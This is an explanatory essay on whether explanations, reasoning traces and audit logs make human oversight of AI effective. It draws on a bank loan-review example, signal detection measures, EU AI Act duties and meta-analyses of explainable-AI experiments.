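# Can Better Explanations and Audit Logs Make Human Oversight of AI Work?

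## What does an overseer do, and what do explanations and logs provide?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means making people responsible for watching an AI system and for stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the law classes as high-risk. A person who does this is called an overseer, or a reviewer if the job is to check particular outputs or actions. An AI output seldom shows how the system arrived at it, so developers increasingly give overseers explanations of individual outputs, the text a model wrote while working, and records of what the system did. Whether this material makes oversight effective depends on what the overseer's job involves and which part of it the material supports.

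The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes oversight as a human operator monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns and trains someone to do it, and that it is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. Under that definition, a bank cannot show that its oversight works by counting the files a person has signed.

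### A reviewer of loan applications

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to read each loan application, estimate the chance that the applicant will default, and recommend approval or refusal. A reviewer opens the file, looks at the recommendation, and confirms it or objects. One applicant asks for €12,000. The system puts her risk of default at 31%, above the bank's limit of 20%, and recommends refusal. The recommendation is wrong because €9,000 of the €11,000 in debts on her credit file is a car loan that she finished paying off in March. With the correct figure, her estimated risk would be 18%. Her bank statements, a few pages further on, show the last instalment. The reviewer has to notice the payment, see that it changes the recommendation, and overturn the refusal before the letter goes out.

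Most loan officers would manage this for one file if they had a free afternoon, but volume makes it harder. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave domain experts a comparable job. The experts had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check a language model's marks on 82 student answers, which is a little under 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

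A reviewer can also hold the role without exercising judgment. *Believing or doubting*, an article from CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes a credit-scoring case in which bank employees systematically relied on the score and never contested it. The suggested decision therefore became the final one, and the court concluded that the employees' intervention was not meaningful.

The task changes again when the system is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a job in many steps and chooses those steps as it goes. An agent at the bank might request the credit file, read the statements, email the applicant's employer, calculate a debt ratio, and draft and send the letter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts this with older systems, whose overseers judged a single prediction or risk score. An agent's overseer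 must review plans, tool calls and intermediate results, which can arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. An early error in a debt figure carries through to the letter. Some steps also have effects of their own, so the overseer must judge whether the agent should contact the employer as well as whether refusal is right. The overseer is often also the user. The loan officer who started the agent to clear her queue also has to approve its steps, and as Mitchell and colleagues point out, she must pursue her own goal and police the agent at the same time.

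### What each tool puts before the reviewer

Explainable AI, or XAI, covers methods for explaining why a system produced an output. One such method, feature attribution, scores how much each part of the input contributed. For the refused applicant, it might start from an average risk of 12%, add 14 points for existing debt and 8 for a short time in her present job, and subtract 3 for her income, which gives the 31%. The reviewer can see that debt raised the estimate most and can check that figure first. But the scores would be the same if she still owed money on the car loan, because they show only how the system used the debt figure, not whether it is correct.

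A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the output. For example, the system would have recommended approval if debts had been below €3,000. This is closer to what the reviewer needs because it shows that the recommendation depends on the debt figure and suggests that the figure is worth checking, though the reviewer still has to find the bank statement to check it.

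A narrative explanation is a written rationale, usually from a language model. Here the model might write a short paragraph about how the applicant's existing debts are high for her income and her recent job change adds uncertainty. The explanation takes a few seconds to read and is well written, but it repeats the false premise.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. It is longer and less tidy than a narrative explanation, and it can contain things that a finished rationale leaves out. In one line of the trace for this application, the model might mention the March instalment and the loan still listed in the credit file, then rely on the credit file. A reviewer who read that line could find the error there, provided the trace is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually produced the output.

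An action trace is the sequence of steps an agent took, with its tool calls and their results. It would show that the agent requested the credit file, that the file was dated in January, and that the agent never opened the bank statements. The trace may not mention a mistake, so the reviewer has to infer one from the date and the missing step, which requires knowing how often credit files go out of date.

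An audit log is a record kept so that others can later reconstruct and check what happened. The bank's log might include the model's version, the inputs it received, its recommendation, the reviewer's name, and the times at which she opened the file and, eleven seconds later, confirmed the refusal. The log may also contain much of an action trace, but an action trace is meant for a reviewer who has a decision to make, whereas an audit log is meant for someone who examines the case afterwards and may be investigating that reviewer.

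### Help during the decision and evidence after it

Timing therefore matters as much as content. If the applicant receives her refusal in May and complains in July, the bank may be able to use the log to establish that the system used an outdated credit file, reverse the decision, and find other applicants with the same problem. But the log did not help her in May. The EDPS considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind, because the operator can still review what the system is doing and step in.

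Oversight can also find faults after individual decisions have been made. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or overrides single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, developers watch how the system behaves over many cases and retrain or redesign it. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Some faults, such as refusing one group of applicants more often than another, are not visible to a reviewer who sees one refusal at a time but can be found in six months of logs. Overseers can use logs to check performance while the system is in service, without waiting for a complaint, but this helps only if they read the logs while there is still something to change.

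Material meant to help a reviewer during a decision has to make her better at catching errors in the time she has. Material meant as evidence instead has to be complete and trustworthy enough for an outsider to reconstruct the decision, which it can be even if it never prevented a mistake.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

A reviewer needs more than information. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

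- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The loan reviewer has it if her objection stops the letter. She lacks it if the bank provides an "object" button and by default ignores what comes through it, which Sterz and colleagues would call a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: the overseer has sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. That includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
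- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep removes this, and so does a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of files she closes has a reason to want something else.

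On their account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for dealing with a risk. To be effective, that person also needs fitting intentions.

Almost all of what explanations and logs provide is epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues chart which features of a system, a person and a workplace help or hinder each of the four conditions. They group explanation methods, what-if analyses and log files as aids to understanding the system, and link that group only to epistemic access. Other factors affect more than one condition. Training can help with all four, while exhaustion damages epistemic access, self-control and intentions. Severe time pressure can remove causal power as well as knowledge, for instance when the overseer has only a split second to override the system.

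Record-keeping has a side effect on a reviewer's intentions, which can be good or bad. A reviewer who expects to justify her decisions may take more care over them. But if she must file a report each time she overrules the system, and doubts she could defend her reasons, she may accept a recommendation she believes is wrong.

The four conditions come from conceptual argument rather than experiment. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing a loan system. The framework is most useful for finding what is missing. For example, even a flawless explanation of the refused loan does not help a reviewer who cannot stop the letter. But the framework provides no way to measure how much a given explanation improves a given reviewer's knowledge.

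### Measuring how well a reviewer catches errors

Signal detection theory offers such a measure. It models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence for one passes a threshold. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treating an error in the AI's output as the signal. A loan reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each file and objects when it is strong enough. Wrong recommendations tend to arouse more suspicion than right ones, but the two ranges overlap.

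The model separates two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones: the distance between the average suspicion that each kind arouses, in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is how much suspicion she needs before she objects. Both follow from two observable rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that she flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that she flags. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out side by side, are:

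d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object.

Suppose the bank's system screens 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A wary reviewer flags 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, while a trusting reviewer flags 40% and 3.7%. The last row of the table adds a reviewer with the same criterion as the wary reviewer but higher sensitivity.

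| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 30 | 95 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Trusting | 20 | 35 | 1.53 | 1.02 |
| Better at telling them apart | 38 | 37 | 2.50 | 0.51 |

The wary and the trusting reviewer are equally good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and differ only in how readily they object. If an explanation moved a reviewer from 20 errors caught to 30 but also raised her false alarms from 35 to 95, it would have made her object more often without helping her tell which files were wrong. A reviewer who had become more discerning would look like the one in the last row, who catches more errors than the wary reviewer and raises far fewer false alarms.

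Accuracy alone doesn't show this when errors are rare. The trusting reviewer is right on 935 files and the wary one on 885, even though the trusting reviewer lets through 30 bad recommendations and the wary one only 20. Someone who confirmed every recommendation without reading it would be right on 950. The best criterion depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and observers can shift theirs to suit the payoffs, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains in its outline of the theory. A bank that cares more about avoiding wrongful refusals than saving time should prefer the wary reviewer.

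The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and right outputs, and they can't be used for a reviewer who flags nothing, because z(0) is infinite. Using them also requires agreement on what counts as an error. This is easy for an outdated debt figure, but Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, where someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

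### Relying too much or too little

Researchers who study how people use AI advice call accepting a wrong output overreliance and rejecting a correct one underreliance. In the table, the trusting reviewer overrelies on 30 files and underrelies on 35. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reserve the term appropriate reliance for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who just goes along with an accurate system does not qualify, even if the results are good.

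Two biases often appear in explanations of overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system did not flag. Anchoring is the tendency for the first judgement a person sees to influence their own. For example, a loan officer who reads "31%" before opening the file may judge the applicant to be riskier than she otherwise would have.

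An explanation could affect sensitivity, the criterion or both. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the overseers are language models, proposes two ways an explanation could do harm: a convincing trace may make flawed and sound recommendations harder to tell apart, or a long one may raise doubts and so increase the number of objections to sound work.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both sensitivity and criterion in people. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The kind of help made no significant difference to sensitivity or overall accuracy, but the criterion shifted. Compared with people who had no AI, those who received only a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present (a shift of −0.19), and those who also received an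 explanation and uncertainty cues needed even less (−0.34). Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this shift. However, the criterion concerns the puzzle, not objections to the AI, and lay participants solving word puzzles differ considerably from loan officers.

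## Why think that better tooling is enough?

Suppose the reviewer at the bank confirms the wrong refusal. The simplest diagnosis is that she did not know the credit file was out of date, and the simplest remedy is to show the file's date on her screen. The general argument for better tooling is similar. Overseers fail because they cannot see what the system did or why. Software can show them, and people who can see an error will usually correct it. An organisation that wants effective oversight should therefore spend its money on explanations, traces and logs.

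Each step is plausible. The first holds because nobody can correct an error without some evidence of it. Even critics of the argument accept this. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see into the loop. AI agents make the need more pressing, since a refusal letter reads the same whether or not the agent opened the bank statements. The second step is largely engineering. An agent's software already handles every prompt, tool call and result, so recording them requires little more than storage. The third step is plausible because most loan officers are competent and would rather not refuse a sound applicant. An officer who sees the March instalment next to the listed car loan knows what it means. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the argument assumes that overseers mostly already have causal power, self-control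 and fitting intentions, but lack epistemic access.

Tools are also easier to roll out than other remedies. A change to the review screen reaches every reviewer on the day the bank installs it, whereas the bank has to train each new employee.

A defender of tooling can also explain away disappointing results. If feature attributions do not help loan reviewers, perhaps a tool that also showed the age of the debt figure would help. This reply is often fair, but a defender could give it after any failure. To make the argument testable, the defender has to name the tool and the improvement it should bring, such as a rise in reviewers' sensitivity to wrong recommendations.

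### From explaining predictions to recording agents

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced Explainable AI, a programme that funded work on machine-learning models that users could understand, trust to the right degree and manage effectively. The models that predicted best were often the hardest to explain. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this trade-off led researchers to look for ways to help users match their trust to a system's reliability.

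An agent's overseer needs to know which files the agent opened, what it sent and whether it skipped a step, and explaining a score does not reveal this. To record such actions, developers have built observability tools, which let people inspect what a running program does. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets standards for these records, is defining a shared vocabulary for agents' actions so that people can read records from different vendors' agents in the same way. Google's approach to agent security includes logging inputs, tool calls, their parameters, outputs and, where feasible, intermediate reasoning. OpenAI has proposed giving users a ledger of an agent's actions, which they could audit without having to approve every step as it happens.

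Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe these efforts in the companion report to the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after its work. To make this possible, developers should log the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. In the refused applicant's case, such a log would show that the agent considered opening the bank statements and decided not to.

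A complete log can still be unreadable, so the *Consensus* has a separate principle of legibility, which asks developers to present an agent's plans, tool choices and reasoning so that reviewers can understand them. Under another principle, human oversight, the contributors acknowledge that nobody can approve every action in a long chain. The *Consensus* therefore supports much of what advocates of tooling want, but it does not endorse the claim that tooling is enough.

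Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, come closer to that claim in *Agentic process evidence*, a paper about code. Colleagues can ask a human programmer about a change after she submits it, but an agent's session ends and leaves nobody to ask. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record that links each change to the agent sessions behind it and identifies the models involved, the software that ran them and an accountable owner. The record can also list the tools used, the instructions supplied and any human reviewers. Software would check it against the organisation's rules before the change goes live, and would call in a person only when needed.

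Kainan and Hershman say a signature can prove that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or that its contents are true. They present a detailed design for better evidence but do not report the system in operation, so they offer no results on whether reviewers with that evidence catch more errors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

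The EU's AI Act treats logging and oversight as separate duties. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations, monitor the system after it reaches the market, and monitor its operation in use. Article 12 does not require anyone to consult the log before a decision takes effect.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer, the organisation using it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with clear and complete instructions. The Act does not specify what type and degree of transparency is appropriate, so a provider could use feature attributions, but Article 13 does not require them.

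Under Article 14, in the European Commission's text, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools available;
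- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Explanations and traces can help with the first and third items. Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, and the last two items depend on having controls and permission to use them.

Article 26, also in the Commission's edition, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also keep the logs that are under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

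A bank could therefore store every event for ten years and still breach Article 26 if it gave the review to a trainee who was not allowed to reverse a refusal. A system that recorded nothing would also break the rules, even if the reviewer had the necessary skill and authority. None of the four articles sets a minimum review time, so a bank would have to work out from general words such as "support" and "effectively overseen" whether fifteen seconds per file is enough.

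These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. All four articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. According to the National Law Review, the December 2027 date, originally 2 August 2026, covers credit assessment. A system already in service before its date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply.

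The Omnibus also softened a broader duty to educate staff about AI. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. The specific duty to assign trained overseers to high-risk systems remains. The legislators evidently did not think that records and transparency would be enough by themselves, though the law does not show that they were right.

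### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on the tooling objection

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them, and that developers and deployers should treat the mental demands of oversight as seriously as the agents' capabilities. They then consider the objection that this is essentially a tooling problem. On this view, better explanations, reasoning traces and richer audit logs will give users what they need, and researchers are already working on them.

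They partly agree, and their own proposals include tools. One is batch review, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the reviewer examines all its changes together. Another is action gating, where the agent cannot take a consequential step until someone has explicitly verified it. They reply that such tools are necessary but insufficient, and they give several reasons.

The reply's first point is that people need certain mental capacities to use an explanation, and using agents weakens those capacities. A loan officer who has stopped working out debt ratios herself is less likely to notice that one looks wrong, however clearly the screen presents it. This is the most distinctive part of the reply and the least well supported. Much of the evidence comes from studies of AI use in general, including a study of brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, and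 from developers' accounts of losing concentration. Mitchell and colleagues describe parts of this evidence as initial or emerging. The evidence makes the worry reasonable but doesn't establish how much a year of supervising agents would reduce a reviewer's ability to catch errors.

They add that explanations can create unwarranted trust, that users rarely engage deeply with each detail, and that explanations can be incorrect and can anchor the user's own judgement. All four are problems for the bank, whose reviewer may skim a long rationale and still feel reassured by it. But a defender of tooling can answer that these are faults of particular designs. The bank could shorten the explanation, check it against the source documents, and show it only after the reviewer has recorded her own view. To rule out this answer, critics would need evidence that the improved designs fail too.

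Mitchell and colleagues argue that no interface improvement can fully fix approval fatigue, in which people scrutinise requests less after repeatedly being asked for approval, or a mismatch between what users can do and how the system operates. They note that even experts rely too heavily on AI slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. For these problems they recommend organisational protocols, such as rotating staff and ensuring that the reviewer is not the person who benefits from approval.

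Tools and protocols are less distinct than this suggests, because software can enforce a protocol. For example, the bank's system could lock a reviewer out after two hours. But the bank would then have to pay a second reviewer to take over, and accept a slower queue if nobody was available. A better screen can't provide any of this, so the organisational part of the reply is harder to answer by promising better design.

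### Five links between an error and its correction

The disagreement is easier to examine if we divide the path from an error to its correction into five steps. We can use the outdated debt figure as an example again.

1. Recorded: the system keeps the evidence of the error, such as the date of the credit file.
2. Faithfully shown: the reviewer's screen presents that evidence accurately.
3. Looked at: the reviewer reads the part of the screen that contains it.
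4. Recognised: she realises that the figure is wrong and that it affects the recommendation.
5. Acted on: she objects, and her objection stops the letter.

Let p₁ be the probability that the evidence is recorded, p₂ the probability that it is faithfully shown given that it is recorded, and so on, with each probability conditional on all the links before it. The chance of stopping the error by this route is then

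P(stopped) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here is an example with invented figures. The system records the evidence of 95% of errors and faithfully shows 80% of what it records. The reviewer looks at 30% of what the screen shows, recognises 60% of the errors she looks at, and successfully acts on 80% of those. She therefore successfully acts on about 11% of all errors (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.11). The table shows what happens to 1,000 errors at each step, first with these figures and then with two improvements.

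| Invented scenario | Recorded | Faithfully shown | Looked at | Recognised | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 950 | 760 | 228 | 137 | 109 (11%) |
| Perfect recording and display | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 144 (14%) |
| Twice the share looked at | 950 | 760 | 456 | 274 | 219 (22%) |

Perfect recording and display would stop 35 more errors per thousand, while doubling the share looked at would stop about 110 more. Improving a link can multiply the number of errors stopped by at most one divided by that link's current probability. Recording and display together have a probability of 0.76, so perfecting them would multiply the number by only 1.32. Looking has a probability of 0.3, so improving it could multiply the number by up to about 3.3.

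The same arithmetic can favour tooling if the figures are different. If the system recorded the evidence of only 20% of errors and nothing else changed, the bank would stop about 2% of errors, and perfect recording would raise that to about 10%. Better logs may well be the best investment for an organisation whose agents leave almost no records. The dispute over tooling is therefore partly about which step of oversight is weakest in practice, and that can differ between a bank that has logged everything for years and a firm that has just installed its first agent.

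The probabilities also affect one another. If the bank asks its reviewer to look at twice as many files in the same working day, she has half as long for each. If her chance of recognising an error then falls from 60% to 30%, the total returns to 11%. Likewise, a trace that faithfully shows everything may run to forty pages and lower the chance that she reads the line that matters.

The product doesn't account for errors that a reviewer might learn of by another route, such as a phone call from the applicant. It also doesn't include false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to nearly everything would score well on recognition but be useless to the bank.

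### Can tools make checking cheaper?

In the table, recording and display improve while looking and recognising stay fixed. A defender of tooling's best reply is that good tools add information and also make it quicker and easier to check, so people may check more.

Suppose the bank's software compares the credit file with the bank statements and places the listed car loan beside the payment that cleared it. The reviewer no longer has to search several pages or remember that credit files go out of date. If she then looked at 50% of errors instead of 30%, and recognised 80% of those instead of 60%, the bank would stop 24% of errors with the original recording and display, and 32% if both were perfect. These figures are also invented, but they show how a tool could stop more errors than the table's doubling of the share looked at, without any change to the reviewer's hours or instructions.

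Bengio and colleagues collect several practices that aim at this kind of saving. One proposal bundles a summary of the agent's plan with its tools' inputs and outputs and indicators of whether it complied with policy, so that a reviewer does not have to assemble them from separate logs. A group of major Chinese developers has committed to flagging critical operations so that users need not monitor every step. Anthropic's measurements of agents in use suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This is consistent with users learning which actions need their attention, but it does not show that they interrupt at the right moments.

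Automated selection could save reviewers still more attention. Under Kainan and Hershman's design, software checks whether the agent used a permitted model or performed a prohibited operation, and people handle the cases the rules do not settle. A similar rule at the bank could send an application to a reviewer whenever the credit file was more than sixty days old. It would catch this applicant's case if someone had thought to write it. Kainan and Hershman note that comparing two recorded fields cannot settle some questions, such as whether a code change meets a requirement written in prose. And a reviewer who gets used to flags may look less carefully at files that have none, which is a form of automation bias.

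The rejoinder also assumes that the reviewer gets to use the time she saves. If a tool cuts a proper check from four minutes to one, the bank can ask her to check four times as many files properly, or it can keep the same number of checks and employ a quarter of the reviewers. Only the first option raises the share of errors that anyone looks at. The bank's managers choose between the two when they set staffing levels and the daily quota.

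## Do explanations help people catch AI errors?

The bank could test its explanations on its own loan officers. It would randomly divide them into three groups and have everyone decide the same few hundred old applications, for which it knows the right decision. One group would see only the application, the second would also see the system's recommendation, and the third would see both plus an explanation. Many experiments on explanations use this design. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) used it to study choices between two options with real-world data. The AI's predictions tended to help people, but explaining the predictions did not specifically improve their decisions.

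### Separating the explanation from the advice

If officers who receive recommendations with explanations outperform officers who work alone, the recommendations may account for the whole improvement. The bank can isolate the effect of the explanations only by comparing officers who received recommendations with explanations to officers who received recommendations without them.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which AI advice with explanations made people more accurate. In all eight, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%.

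When the AI is much more accurate than the participants, an explanation can raise their scores while making them worse at catching its errors. Suppose the AI is right about 87 reviews out of 100, and participants accept its verdict 70% of the time whether it is right or wrong. There are only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong verdict gets the right one. Participants then score about 65 (0.7 × 87 + 0.3 × 13). If a persuasive explanation leads them to accept 90% of all verdicts, their score rises to about 80 (0.9 × 87 + 0.1 × 13), but they catch only about one of the AI's 13 errors instead of about four. An overseer's job is to catch those errors, so the explanation has made oversight worse. A useful experiment therefore reports what people did when the AI was wrong, and preferably uses a task at which people and the AI are about equally good.

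### What the pooled experiments show

Meta-analyses on explanations combine the results of many experiments. They express each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

In an early meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) synthesized nine papers. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the field, counts 44 studies in those papers. AI support with explanations improved people's performance, but the meta-analysis found no effect of the explanations when it compared this support with the AI's predictions alone.

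In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) reviewed three times as many articles, 27 in all, covering 33 studies. The comparison with unaided people included about 4,600 participants, and the comparison with unexplained advice about 7,700. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that its design or reporting had distorted the result, for instance because the researchers did not describe how they assigned people to groups or removed participants afterwards. Seventeen studies had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and 4 had a high risk.

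| Comparison in Haag's meta-analysis | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – all except the high-risk studies | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

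An effect of 0.09 is very small. In one of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where people judged beer reviews, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. An effect of 0.09 there would raise accuracy by less than half a point, or one extra correct answer in roughly 220 reviews.

Even this may overstate the benefit, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The four high-risk studies show a benefit more than five times that of the low-risk ones, and when the high-risk studies are excluded, the interval includes zero. Haag reports the effect in the middle group as significant, with p = 0.02, but the interval given for it also includes zero. That row therefore needs some caution. A statistical test showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only positive results.

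More data are unlikely to show a large effect. Haag's 2024 version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, covered 14 papers and had the same average, 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. Almost doubling the number of papers narrowed the interval but did not change the estimate. The studies also broadly agree. When Haag removed five unusual estimates out of 68, most of the variation beyond chance disappeared and the average was 0.10.

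The kind of explanation made no reliable difference either. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The pooled studies don't support a general preference for counterfactuals, even though one looked promising for the refused applicant. However, the interval for counterfactuals, from −0.26 to 0.21, is too wide to rule out a modest benefit.

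Other meta-analyses measure whether adding a person helps at all. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 effect sizes from more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find new studies and add them to the calculation, estimates the shortfall at −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The intervals overlap, so the newer figure does not show that the problem is getting worse. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining the two brought gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. This is discouraging for organisations that hope reviewers will improve on a system more accurate than they are.

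Haag's scores cover every decision, whether the AI was right or wrong. An average near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong.

### Bansal and colleagues on evenly matched teams

Bansal and colleagues designed their study to tell these apart. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law-school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and an extra bonus for high overall accuracy. On the reviews, the extra bonus began above 90%, so participants couldn't earn it just by copying the AI.

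Every group with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was an argument of up to two sentences that the researchers adapted from a textbook.

People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence 89%. People who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time, and explanations did not significantly improve on showing the confidence figure in any of the three tasks. Expert-written explanations for the reviews did no better than the automatic ones, so the quality of the automatic explanations was probably not the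 problem.

Overall accuracy barely changed because the effect of explanations depended on whether the AI was right. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the answer was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and the logic questions when the answer was wrong. In signal detection terms, participants became less likely to object to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The next section covers how explanations produce this effect.

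On the book reviews, by contrast, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could see the AI was wrong, and may have learned to rely on it less, because most of its mistakes were on reviews that most people judged correctly by themselves.

The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which argued for the two leading answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but those who doubted its answer to a logic question still had to find the right one, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

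Few people seem to have used the explanations to check anything. The researchers classified a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked. In that sample, 138 mentioned using the explanation, but only 17 mentioned using it to validate the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlighted words to skim the review faster.

A confidence figure is a demanding baseline for explanations. A bank whose screen shows only "refuse" might help its reviewers by adding the system's confidence, provided that figure is well calibrated. This takes far less work than building explanations.

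### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that results like these come from a narrow range of tasks. On their account, people decide whether to rely on the AI or engage with the task by weighing the effort of each against what they stand to gain. Reading an argument about a logic question takes about as much work as thinking about the question, so the explanation doesn't make checking easier and people have no new reason to check.

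We can put a simplified version of the account in a formula. Checking is worthwhile when

q × r × B > C

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, r is the chance that a check would find and correct the error, B is the value of a right answer, and C is the cost of checking. An explanation can reduce overreliance by lowering C or raising r. If it does neither, the account predicts no change.

To test this, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. One version of the explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

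In small mazes (10 × 10 squares) and medium ones (25 × 25), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with the highlighted path as without it, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In large mazes (50 × 50), which take real effort to solve, people with the path accepted wrong suggestions less often and were more accurate.

People who received the same path as a list of directions (left, up, right, up) accepted wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the path highlighted, and no less often than people who received no explanation. The list and the highlighted path gave the same information and differed only in how much effort they took to use. The researchers then made errors even easier to spot by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, though there were only 15 of them.

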